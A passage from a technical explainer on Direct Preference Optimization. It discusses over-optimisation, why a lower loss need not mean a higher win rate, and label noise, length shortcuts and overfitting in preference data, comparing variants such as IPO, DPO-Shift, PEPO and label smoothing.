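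A gentler version penalises a low implicit reward for the chosen answer. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds −log σ(chosen reward) to the loss, which has the strongest effect when the reward is negative. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instead let the developer decide whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely. One version of their method makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Another makes both less likely, which suits a model that already writes better answers than the dataset contains.

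DPO-Shift weakens the push against the rejected answer. It multiplies that answer's implicit reward by a factor f, slightly below 1:

L = −log σ(chosen reward − f × rejected reward)

Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, when the two answers' gradients overlap, a smaller f leaves the chosen answer more probable after each step than DPO would. The overlap was positive in 71 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs. But a smaller f usually also reduces the reward margin, and reward accuracy fell steadily as they lowered f from 0.95 to 0.5.

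The effect on the chosen answers was large. With f at 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. The effect on quality was much less clear. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o graded out of 10, the results were:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
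| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

At the setting that cut perplexity to a quarter, neither model scored higher with DPO-Shift than with DPO. Across all 16 settings, including some that changed f during training, DPO-Shift beat DPO in seven for Llama and three for Qwen. The paper also reports better win rates for DPO-Shift, but the grader was told to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference, which favours a method designed to stay close to it.

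Filtering the data worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates more than it did with the added SFT term. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. The drawback is that this filtering discards at least 85 per cent of the dataset, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that such pairs may still contain useful information for a different training method.

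D'Oosterlinck and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite of filtering, because they want the two answers to be as alike as possible. They had GPT-4 Turbo slightly improve Llama 3 8B Instruct's own answers, then used the original as the rejected answer and the revision as the chosen one. These pairs gave better results than three other datasets built from the same prompts. The two findings are compatible if the kind of difference matters more than the amount, which would fit with the number of edits between two answers being a poor predictor of displacement. A revision that corrects a wrong number gives the model something to learn, whereas two equally good refusals differ only in ways that don't matter.

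### A tool-calling agent

In some settings, the chosen reward is still a useful warning. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle simulated customer-service requests. Tang compared the model's successful and failed attempts at the same task and found where they diverged. The action from the successful attempt at that point became the chosen answer, and the action from the failed attempt became the rejected answer, which gave 161 pairs.

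Tang ran DPO with 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length, and reports three of them in detail:

| Chosen reward | Reward margin | Reward accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | score on banking tasks collapsed to 0.01 |
| −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

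The run with the highest margin and accuracy was among the failures. Across the 16 runs, Tang found that a positive chosen reward was the best sign of a good checkpoint. This makes sense for these data because the chosen answers were the agent's own successful actions. When those actions became less likely, the agent was losing behaviour that had worked, and few other actions would correctly handle a request to change a booking.

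The evidence is thin, however. Tang used one model and one benchmark, and built the training pairs from the same tasks used for testing. The two failed runs also trained for longer than the successful one, so the negative chosen reward may have been a symptom of too much training.

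## Does a lower DPO loss mean answers that people prefer?

A lower DPO loss tends to go with better answers early in training, while the model is still close to its reference model. Later, the loss can keep falling, even on held-out pairs, while the model's answers win fewer comparisons. This decline in true quality despite an improving loss is called over-optimisation.

### Win rates that rise and then fall

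Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2024. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained the models for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β. At four points during training and again at the end, they had each model summarise 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset.

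A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference, which increases the KL divergence. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. The same thing happened within individual runs. Most runs with a small β reached their best win rate after a quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The model had trained on each pair at most once, so repetition can't explain the decline.

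The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference at a given β and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model over-optimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. The IPO loss is lowest at a fixed margin, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Correcting for summary length did not remove the hump. The researchers found similar curves with a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, on the HH-RLHF dialogue data.

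For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the reward accuracy correlated much with the win rate. For IPO, reward accuracy correlated weakly and positively with the win rate, but only because larger models both fit the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared.

Mixing losses for different values of β could hide a relationship between loss and win rate that exists at any single β. But reward accuracy, which doesn't depend on the scale of the margins, didn't predict win rate either. A win rate from 256 comparisons also has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which would obscure a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

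### A formula for the hump

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the quality of the answers. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss.

The expression in brackets is the average gain per unit of distance from the reference model. It shrinks as d grows and eventually turns negative. R peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

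As an invented example, let R be the gain in win rate in percentage points, with α = 10 and β = 4:

| KL divergence | d | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 64 | 8 | 13.5 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early. In this example, raising the KL divergence from 4 to 20 adds only 3.4 points, and raising it further to 64 loses more than that.

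The formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a hump-shaped curve but don't establish this particular equation. A developer would also have to grade some answers before using the formula to predict the peak of a new run, because its constants come from measured win rates.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

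In RLHF, over-optimisation occurs because the reward model scores some of the language model's new answers too highly. DPO uses neither a reward model nor new answers, so the cause of the same decline is less obvious.

Rafailov and colleagues trace it to the fact that the loss lets the model move probability to answers outside the dataset. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to choose paths through a branching tree, first on three example paths and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data. The amount varied between repeated DPO runs.

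Mistakes about unseen answers also affect the output directly, because the implicit reward depends on the answer's probability. If training accidentally raises an unseen answer's implicit reward by 1, the answer becomes about 22,000 times as probable when β is 0.1, but only 7.4 times as probable when β is 0.5. This would help explain why over-optimisation was worse in the runs with a small β.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

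Chen, Malladi and colleagues followed a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through one epoch of DPO on HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint they measured its ranking accuracy and win rate, the latter on 500 answers graded by GPT-4. They also measured how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on test pairs was still going down.

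The model was still getting better on new pairs, whereas in ordinary overfitting the loss on test pairs would have been rising. But the answers in those pairs came from the dataset, and the win rate depends on answers that the model writes itself. A larger test set of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, and a developer who waited for the test loss to rise would have stopped training too late.

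Unfamiliar prompts can't explain the decline in win rate either, because Chen and colleagues measured it on prompts from the training set.

They then varied how strongly the reference model influences the loss, using

L = −log σ(β [log(p(chosen)/p(rejected)) + γ log(p_ref(rejected)/p_ref(chosen))])

With γ = 1 the objective is ordinary DPO, and with γ = 0 it doesn't use the reference model. A larger γ gives the reference model more influence. In models trained with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when γ was larger.

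The researchers suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model learned in pretraining. They didn't test this directly, and their win rates come from one model and one dataset. But the pattern is consistent with the summarisation experiments, where the win rate rose and then fell as models moved away from their references.

### What should a score based on preferences measure?

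These experiments show that loss and win rate diverge, but not why we should trust win rate over loss. Zhang and Ranganath argue that we should, starting from how people collect preference data. Someone chooses the prompts, models write the answers, and a judge compares them. A score for a new model should therefore depend on the prompts, the judge, the model's answers and an opponent's answers.

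Their argument has two premises:

1. Consider one prompt, a model that always gives the same answer and an opponent that always gives another. The model's score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers its answer. Otherwise, a model that only gives answers the judge dislikes could score well.
2. The score must count each answer as often as it occurs. If a model behaves like model X 70 per cent of the time and like model Y the rest, its score must be 70 per cent of X's score plus 30 per cent of Y's. The same goes for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

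Any model is a mixture of simpler models that each give a single answer. By premise 2, its score is therefore a weighted average of the scores of those simpler models, and premise 1 fixes what each of those can be. The only possible score is

average of h(probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the opponent's)

where h is any function that always increases, and the average runs over the prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy don't qualify, because they give each pair in the dataset the same weight even if the model would almost never write either answer.

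Premise 2 is easier to dispute. It makes the score a plain average, so a model gets no credit for giving varied answers. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding rare but terrible answers might also want a different rule. The conclusion also leaves open the choice of h and opponent, and changing either can change which of two models scores higher. The argument covers only what preference data can establish, so a model that confidently states falsehoods can still have a high win rate if judges prefer its answers.

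### A lower loss with a lower win rate

A loss is a safe guide only if every reduction in it means a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath call this property win-rate correspondence and give two reasons why DPO lacks it.

One reason is that the pairs in the dataset stay fixed while the model changes. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The judge prefers A to B 80 per cent of the time, B to C 80 per cent, and A to C 94 per cent. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 45 per cent each and C 10 per cent. The dataset contains only comparisons of A with B, and β is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

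The table compares the reference model with three models that training might produce. The win rates are against the reference model, with ties counting as half:

| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Shifts from B to A | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 0.507 | 56.4% | 0.12 |
| Mostly gives C | 32% | 8% | 60% | 0.500 | 34.9% | 0.83 |
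| Ideal result of RLHF | 79.1% | 19.8% | 1.1% | 0.500 | 61.7% | 0.26 |

The model that mostly gives C has a lower loss than the reference model (0.500 compared with 0.693), but also a lower win rate (34.9 per cent compared with 50). The ideal model's loss is also 0.500, the lowest possible on these data. The two losses are equal because both models make A four times as probable as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. Their KL divergences differ because KL divergence depends on how often a model gives each answer, including C.

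Collecting the pairs from the reference model wouldn't reliably solve this, because a model that rarely gives C at the start would produce few comparisons that include it. A more thorough solution is to collect new comparisons throughout training, each between an answer from the current model and one from the reference model.

Even then, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, because the loss measures how well the model's margins predict the judge's choices. Suppose a model gives A 98 per cent of the time, and B and C 1 per cent each. Its win rate against the same reference model is 67 per cent. But its margin between A and B implies that the judge would choose B over A once in 99 comparisons, and the judge actually does so once in five. Each of those choices adds heavily to the loss. On fresh comparisons, the model's average loss is 0.753, compared with 0.693 for the reference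 model, so a developer who chose the model with the lower loss would keep the untrained reference model.

This model has arguably moved too far from the reference model. With β = 1, DPO is supposed to balance the win rate against closeness to the reference, and the ideal model gives A only 79 per cent of the time. Zhang and Ranganath give another three-answer example, in which the model with the lower loss (0.59 against 0.64) is worse on both counts. Its win rate is 69 per cent, against just over 70 for the other model, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.87, against 0.86. These differences are tiny, but one case is enough to prove that a lower DPO loss guarantees neither a better win rate nor a closer match to the reference.

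The proof doesn't show how often loss and win rate disagree in practice. Only experiments can show whether loss is still a useful measure in most cases.

### When training loss did track the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath also tested methods that directly optimise a form of win rate, and found that the loss was informative for these methods. They include RLHF and use reinforcement learning on answers that the model writes during training.

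They used two dialogue datasets and the same 2.8-billion-parameter model as in their SFT experiments. For each dataset they tried three versions of h, four strengths of the KL penalty, and three ways of estimating the judge's preferences, for 72 combinations in total. The final win rates against the starting model ranged from about 34 to 70 per cent, so some runs made the model considerably worse.

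A lower training loss generally went with a higher win rate on test prompts, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.00008). If each of the 72 combinations counts as one point, the rank correlation is roughly −0.45, which is clear but far from perfect. Win rate had no statistically significant relationship with the choice of h, the strength of the penalty or the way of estimating preferences.

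This result supports their theory. In these methods the loss, apart from the KL penalty, estimates a win rate on answers from the current model. A low loss therefore means that the judge used in training rates those answers highly. That would be less reassuring if the judge's preferences differed from those of the people the developer wants to please. In the experiments the training judge's preferences were close to the final judge's, because the final judge had also labelled the data used to train the other judges.

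Having the right objective didn't guarantee good results, though, because the optimisation often went badly. DPO matched its predicted win rates when β was large but fell below them when β was small. In the summarisation experiments, over-optimisation was also greatest when β was small.

### Newer and larger models

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) report more recent evidence in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They used preference pairs from UltraFeedback to run DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama families, and on the 34-billion-parameter Yi model. All four had been through SFT. After every epoch, each model answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B compared these answers with the ones the same model gave before DPO.

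For every model, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the best win rate, and checkpoints with a higher loss tended to have better win rates. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore probably have been too early, as it often is in SFT over several epochs. In the one-epoch run by Chen and colleagues, it would have been too late, so developers can't correct the error by always stopping a little before or a little after the lowest loss.

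Barla and colleagues use a single random seed, so some of the differences between checkpoints may be due to chance. They also go too far in arguing that nobody can monitor the win rate during training. An epoch of DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, while generating and grading the AlpacaEval answers took about half an hour on one of their faster processors.

Their remedy, PEPO, trains several models and favours tokens to which all of them give a relatively high probability. It splits the preference pairs into equal parts and trains a separate set of LoRA weights on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss that requires smaller margins. At each step of generation, it takes the lowest probability that any of the models gives each possible next token, then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.

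For example, suppose two models assign these probabilities to the next token:

| Token | First model | Second model | Average | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Y | 25% | 60% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| Z | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Only one model gives X a high probability, so PEPO treats that probability as a possible mistake. Because the models were trained on different pairs, they are less likely to overrate the same bad answer.

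With enough models in the group, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling. Two were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Adding more hurt the 7-billion-parameter models, since each then trained on fewer pairs. PEPO also beat two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. One of these, χ²PO, uses a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the other adds an SFT term to DPO:

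| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These win rates come from each method's best epoch, chosen on the same test, so all of them are probably a little too high.

Barla and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, PEPO does nearly as well as any model whose usual answers are well represented in the dataset. Comparable guarantees for DPO require the data to cover practically every possible answer. But the proof assumes that the number of prompts and answers is limited and that the model can set each answer's probability separately. It also requires more models than they use in practice. With one prompt, 20 possible answers and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem requires 32 models, but three worked best in their own test with one prompt and 20 answers.

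PEPO has practical drawbacks too. It has to run every model in the group for each token, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further. An exact version, which accepts or rejects whole answers, gave better win rates but took about 80 hours to answer and grade the AlpacaEval prompts on an older processor, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version.

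### Choosing training settings by loss

Developers also use validation loss to choose settings such as β and the learning rate. Mahadik (2026) tested this in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, using a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes from one family. The settings with the lowest validation loss correlated only weakly with those that gave the best benchmark results. Even a weak correlation may help developers rule out very bad settings.

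The best learning rate also changed with model size, and settings that suited one dataset didn't carry over to another. Mahadik therefore recommends tuning DPO separately for each model, dataset and goal, and found that short trial runs can greatly reduce the compute this takes.

Some developers already ignore the loss during DPO. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on their agent for answering questions about images, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose one by its accuracy on development questions. In Tang's customer-service experiments, a large reward margin did not indicate a good run. In the successful run, the share of retail tasks in which the agent took all the right actions rose from 41 to 46 per cent.

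Win rate alone isn't enough to choose settings either. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares DPO with a new method, MMPO, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3 8B, DPO with β = 0.01 had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 64.5 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for MMPO. But that DPO model did 1.5 per cent worse than MMPO on a collection of general benchmarks.

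The conflict was much greater for a model with 135 million parameters. The DPO version with the best benchmark accuracy had a win rate of 6.2 per cent, while the MMPO version chosen in the same way had 61.9 per cent. DPO's results also depended heavily on β, so a developer using DPO would need to check both the win rate and benchmark accuracy at each value.

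## How do preference datasets lead to overfitting?

Preference datasets are easy to overfit because most pairs have only one label, some labels are wrong, and the same answer can appear in many pairs. The preferred answers also tend to share superficial features, such as greater length, and the data include only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write. Some of these problems raise the loss on held-out pairs, so developers can notice them, but others affect held-out and training pairs equally, and developers can't detect those from the validation loss.

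### One vote read as certainty

Ideal DPO training multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of judges who prefer the chosen answer. When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a 60 per cent majority multiplies the odds by about 58 and a 90 per cent majority by about 3.5 billion. If all the judges agree, the factor is infinite.

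Most preference datasets record one vote per pair, so every pair appears unanimous. Suppose 80 per cent of people would prefer answer A to answer B. The correct factor is then about a million, but a dataset with one vote on this pair implies an infinite factor, and one time in five that factor favours B. Asking three people only partly helps, because all three would still agree 52 per cent of the time.

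Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude from this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty becomes ineffective. A larger β normally keeps the model closer to its reference by making the exponent smaller. But infinity raised to any positive power is still infinity, so for a unanimous pair the ideal model never gives the rejected answer, whatever β is.

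"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that RLHF overfits less because its separate reward model usually underfits. When every label favours the same response, fitting the labels perfectly would require an infinite difference in reward. Real reward models, which developers often regularise, give finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

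To demonstrate the problem, they trained a toy model with three possible answers on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO-trained model produced only A at every β they tried. They also found that DPO drives the probability of an answer that never wins to zero. In a dataset where each answer appears only once, every rejected answer is one that never wins.

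These experiments didn't involve a language model, and real training stops long before any probability reaches zero. A language model also uses the same weights for all pairs, so votes on similar pairs can partly average out, at least until the model has made enough passes over the data to memorise each pair. The formula is best read as showing the direction in which longer training moves the model.

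### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed the IPO loss (identity preference optimisation) to avoid this problem:

L = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected))

The quantity h is the log-probability the chosen answer has gained relative to the rejected one, which is DPO's reward margin before it is multiplied by β. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. If h goes above 5, the loss rises again, which pushes h back towards 5.

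When a pair has conflicting votes, the best compromise is h = (2α − 1)/(2β). The table compares the factors for the two losses:

| Share preferring the chosen answer | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 59,000 | 12 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | infinite | 148 |

The same β doesn't give the same strength of penalty in both columns, so the smaller numbers for IPO are not an advantage in themselves. The important difference is that IPO's last number is finite, so β still has an effect on unanimous pairs. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and everyone prefers the first, IPO's ideal model gives the first 99 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 but only 62 per cent with β = 1.

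A drawback of IPO's fixed target, as Chen and colleagues point out, is that it adds the same constant to the reference model's preference on every pair. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 5 in log-probability, even perfect IPO training with β = 0.1 leaves that answer more probable.

### How noisy are the labels?

Judges disagree often enough for a single vote to matter. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, and a second group, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired only for evaluation, agreed 77 per cent of the time. If every pair were equally hard, 73 per cent agreement would mean that about one label in six goes against the majority view. Not all of these labels are mistakes, since people can reasonably want different things from an answer.

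Careful collection can produce much cleaner data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Agreement was 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the researchers calculated this after keeping only the three most similar judgements on each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely, so it doesn't show how often people agreed before the data was cleaned.

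To find out what wrong labels do to a model, researchers deliberately swap the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) gives these win rates for DPO against the SFT model:

| Share of labels flipped | HH-RLHF dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.4% | 72.2% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 64.6% |
| 40% | 69.8% | 56.1% |

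Even with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, DPO improved on SFT. This makes sense because most labels are still correct, so the average update is in the right direction. The harm from flipped labels also depends on the dataset. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), flipping 40 per cent of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 51 to 29 per cent on Reddit summaries, but only from 80 to 70 per cent on helpful dialogue.

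Randomly flipped labels probably do less harm than real errors. A tired annotator may favour whichever answer looks more thorough, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated both kinds of error with a simple statistical model and measured the angle between the preference the model learned and the true one. With DPO's loss, the angle averaged 0.38 radians when the flips were random and 0.59 when they depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers.

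### One answer in many pairs

Pairs that share an answer can cause overfitting within a single epoch. When an InstructGPT contractor ranked nine answers, each answer appeared in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, their reward model overfitted after one pass.

One pass over the pairs trained the reward model on each answer up to eight times, because each of nine ranked answers appears in eight of the 36 pairs. A reward model that memorised which of the nine answers ranked best could get the remaining pairs containing that answer right without learning what makes answers good. The 36 pairs also contain far less information than 36 separate judgements would, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28.

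The solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. The program scores each of the nine answers once, computes the average loss over the 36 pairs and updates the weights, so each answer affects only one update per epoch. The averaging also stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The reward model no longer overfitted, and both its accuracy and its loss on validation data improved considerably. Training also took less computation, since the program no longer had to process each answer separately for every pair.

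Developers can miss overfitting if pairs from one ranking end up in both the training set and the validation set, because a model that has memorised the answers will do well on both. Ouyang and colleagues kept all of a user's prompts in the same set.

More recently, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took similar precautions in *HelpSteer3*. They built a system in which one model criticises an answer and another edits it, and trained a reward model to prefer a good edit to either a bad edit or no edit. Because the two pairs share the good edit, they put both pairs in the same batch, which gave a slightly lower validation loss and higher accuracy than separate batches.

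They also limited training to one epoch because earlier studies suggested that reward models of this type overfit if trained for longer. Their own validation loss was lowest at step 80 of 94, but this is weak evidence of overfitting within the epoch because they saved a checkpoint only every ten steps. DPO fits its implicit reward with the same kind of loss, so a DPO dataset that uses every pair from a ranking probably carries the same risk.

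### Length as a shortcut

If people choose the longer answer more often than not, a model can lower its loss by favouring length. This pattern is easy to learn, and DPO can turn a mild preference for length in the data into a strong one in the model.

Suppose that in a dataset, an answer with 100 extra tokens wins 62 per cent of the time, other things being equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those extra tokens are worth a reward of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the model has learned a constant reward per token, 300 extra tokens are worth 1.5 and multiply the odds by about 3.3 million. The dataset may contain no pair that differs this much in length, and people might dislike an answer that long.

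Rafailov and colleagues calculated how much length alone could explain the variation in implicit reward across summaries written by their models. Length explained far more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. At every model size, it also explained more when the penalty kept the model closer to its reference. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from its reference, relies on the simplest features of the data.

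Validation loss can't reveal that a model has learned to favour longer answers as a shortcut, because longer answers also win more often in the held-out pairs. A test for this needs pairs in which length doesn't predict quality. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, compares correct answers with versions that contain a deliberate error, and makes some of the wrong answers longer or adds headings and lists to them.

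Wang and colleagues used it to test two reward models that they had built from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one on the English part of their dataset and the other on the multilingual part:

| Comparison | English data | Multilingual data |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Wrong answer longer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Wrong answer longer, with formatting | 54.9% | 76.7% |

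The two models were equally accurate when length gave no clue, so the difference in the other rows probably comes from what they learned about style from the datasets. A third model, trained only on the programming data, scored 94 per cent when style favoured the correct answer and 52 per cent when it favoured the wrong one. Nvidia had asked the annotators of the programming data to consider whether the code had enough comments, so the shortcut partly reflects those instructions.

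Wang and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning. The English one, which favoured long answers more strongly, raised the score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. The English data may have been more useful for training on hard questions. But a language model graded the test, and a bias towards long answers in that grader could have produced much of the difference.

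### Answers outside the dataset

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different answers of 50 tokens. A typical preference dataset contains two answers to each prompt.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the pattern in the earlier three-answer examples holds more generally. If a model minimises the DPO loss, shrinking its probabilities for all the answers in the dataset by the same factor keeps the loss at its minimum, whichever answers outside the dataset gain the freed probability.

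Off-policy data, meaning pairs written by other models, make overfitting worse. The dataset may contain few of the answers that the trained model would give, and no judge has compared the rest. Suppose the SFT model often opens its replies with a false claim that none of the other models makes. No pair penalises the claim, so the loss can reach its minimum while the model keeps making it.

Training on one answer also changes the likelihood of others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair and found that the chosen answer and an answer with a similar meaning both became more likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed. Training can therefore improve answers outside the data. However, a step on a whole dataset made many of the chosen answers less likely (likelihood displacement), so the combined effect of many pairs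 is hard to predict.

### Zephyr and the meaning of "overfitting"

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, an open chat model from 2023, with DPO on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. After one epoch, its reward accuracy on the training pairs was close to 100 per cent, which they called strong overfitting. Yet its scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval did not suffer, and their best version was trained with DPO for three epochs.

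"Overfitting" can mean several things that don't always occur together. One is memorising the training pairs, as Zephyr did. Another is a rising loss on held-out pairs, which can happen even when the model is no worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Suppose 80 per cent of held-out pairs have a reward margin of 1 and the rest have a margin of −1. The average loss is 0.51. If further training multiplies every margin by four, the loss rises to 0.82, which is higher than an untrained model's 0.693. The reward accuracy is still 80 per cent, but the model has become overconfident in its judgements.

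Developers want to avoid worse answers, and Zephyr shows that memorising the preference pairs doesn't necessarily lead to them. Answers can also get worse without memorisation, as they did for the Pythia model whose win rate fell within its first epoch. The evidence from Zephyr is limited, though, because MT-Bench has only 80 conversations and could have missed a small decline, and neither benchmark was designed to detect lost knowledge or rare but serious errors.

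### Which remedies help?

Raising β is the simplest remedy, and it works on pairs with divided votes. For a 90 per cent majority, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the ideal factor from 3.5 billion to 81. For single votes the ideal factor stays infinite, although in practice a larger β still keeps the model closer to its reference. However, models closer to their reference relied more on length in the summarisation experiments. A low β also sometimes gives the best answers, as 0.01 did for Llama 3 8B in the comparison with MMPO.

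IPO limited over-optimisation better than DPO in the same summarisation experiments, and it generally kept the models closer to their reference models at the same β. But the experiments covered only one family of small models and one main task, so they are weak evidence that IPO is better in general.

Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong. Its loss for a pair with margin m is

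L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), so a single vote no longer pushes m towards infinity. With ε = 0.1, the model treats every label as if it had won 90 per cent of the votes.

Recent results are poor despite this sensible theory. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compared it with ordinary DPO on seven test sets, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Label smoothing lost 18 of the 21 comparisons. Luo and colleagues flipped labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for two epochs. A separate reward model then compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels:

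| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than making no correction for flipped labels, even though Luo and colleagues gave it the true share of flipped labels, ε. One possible reason is that it weakens the training signal from correct labels as well as wrong ones. At the start of training, its gradient on each pair is 1 − 2ε times DPO's, or 40 per cent as large when ε is 0.3, so the model may have learned less in a short run. rDPO also uses the known error rate, but it corrects the loss so that the effects of flipped labels cancel out on average, and it recovered part of the lost quality. Both methods use the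 error rate, which developers rarely know for real data.

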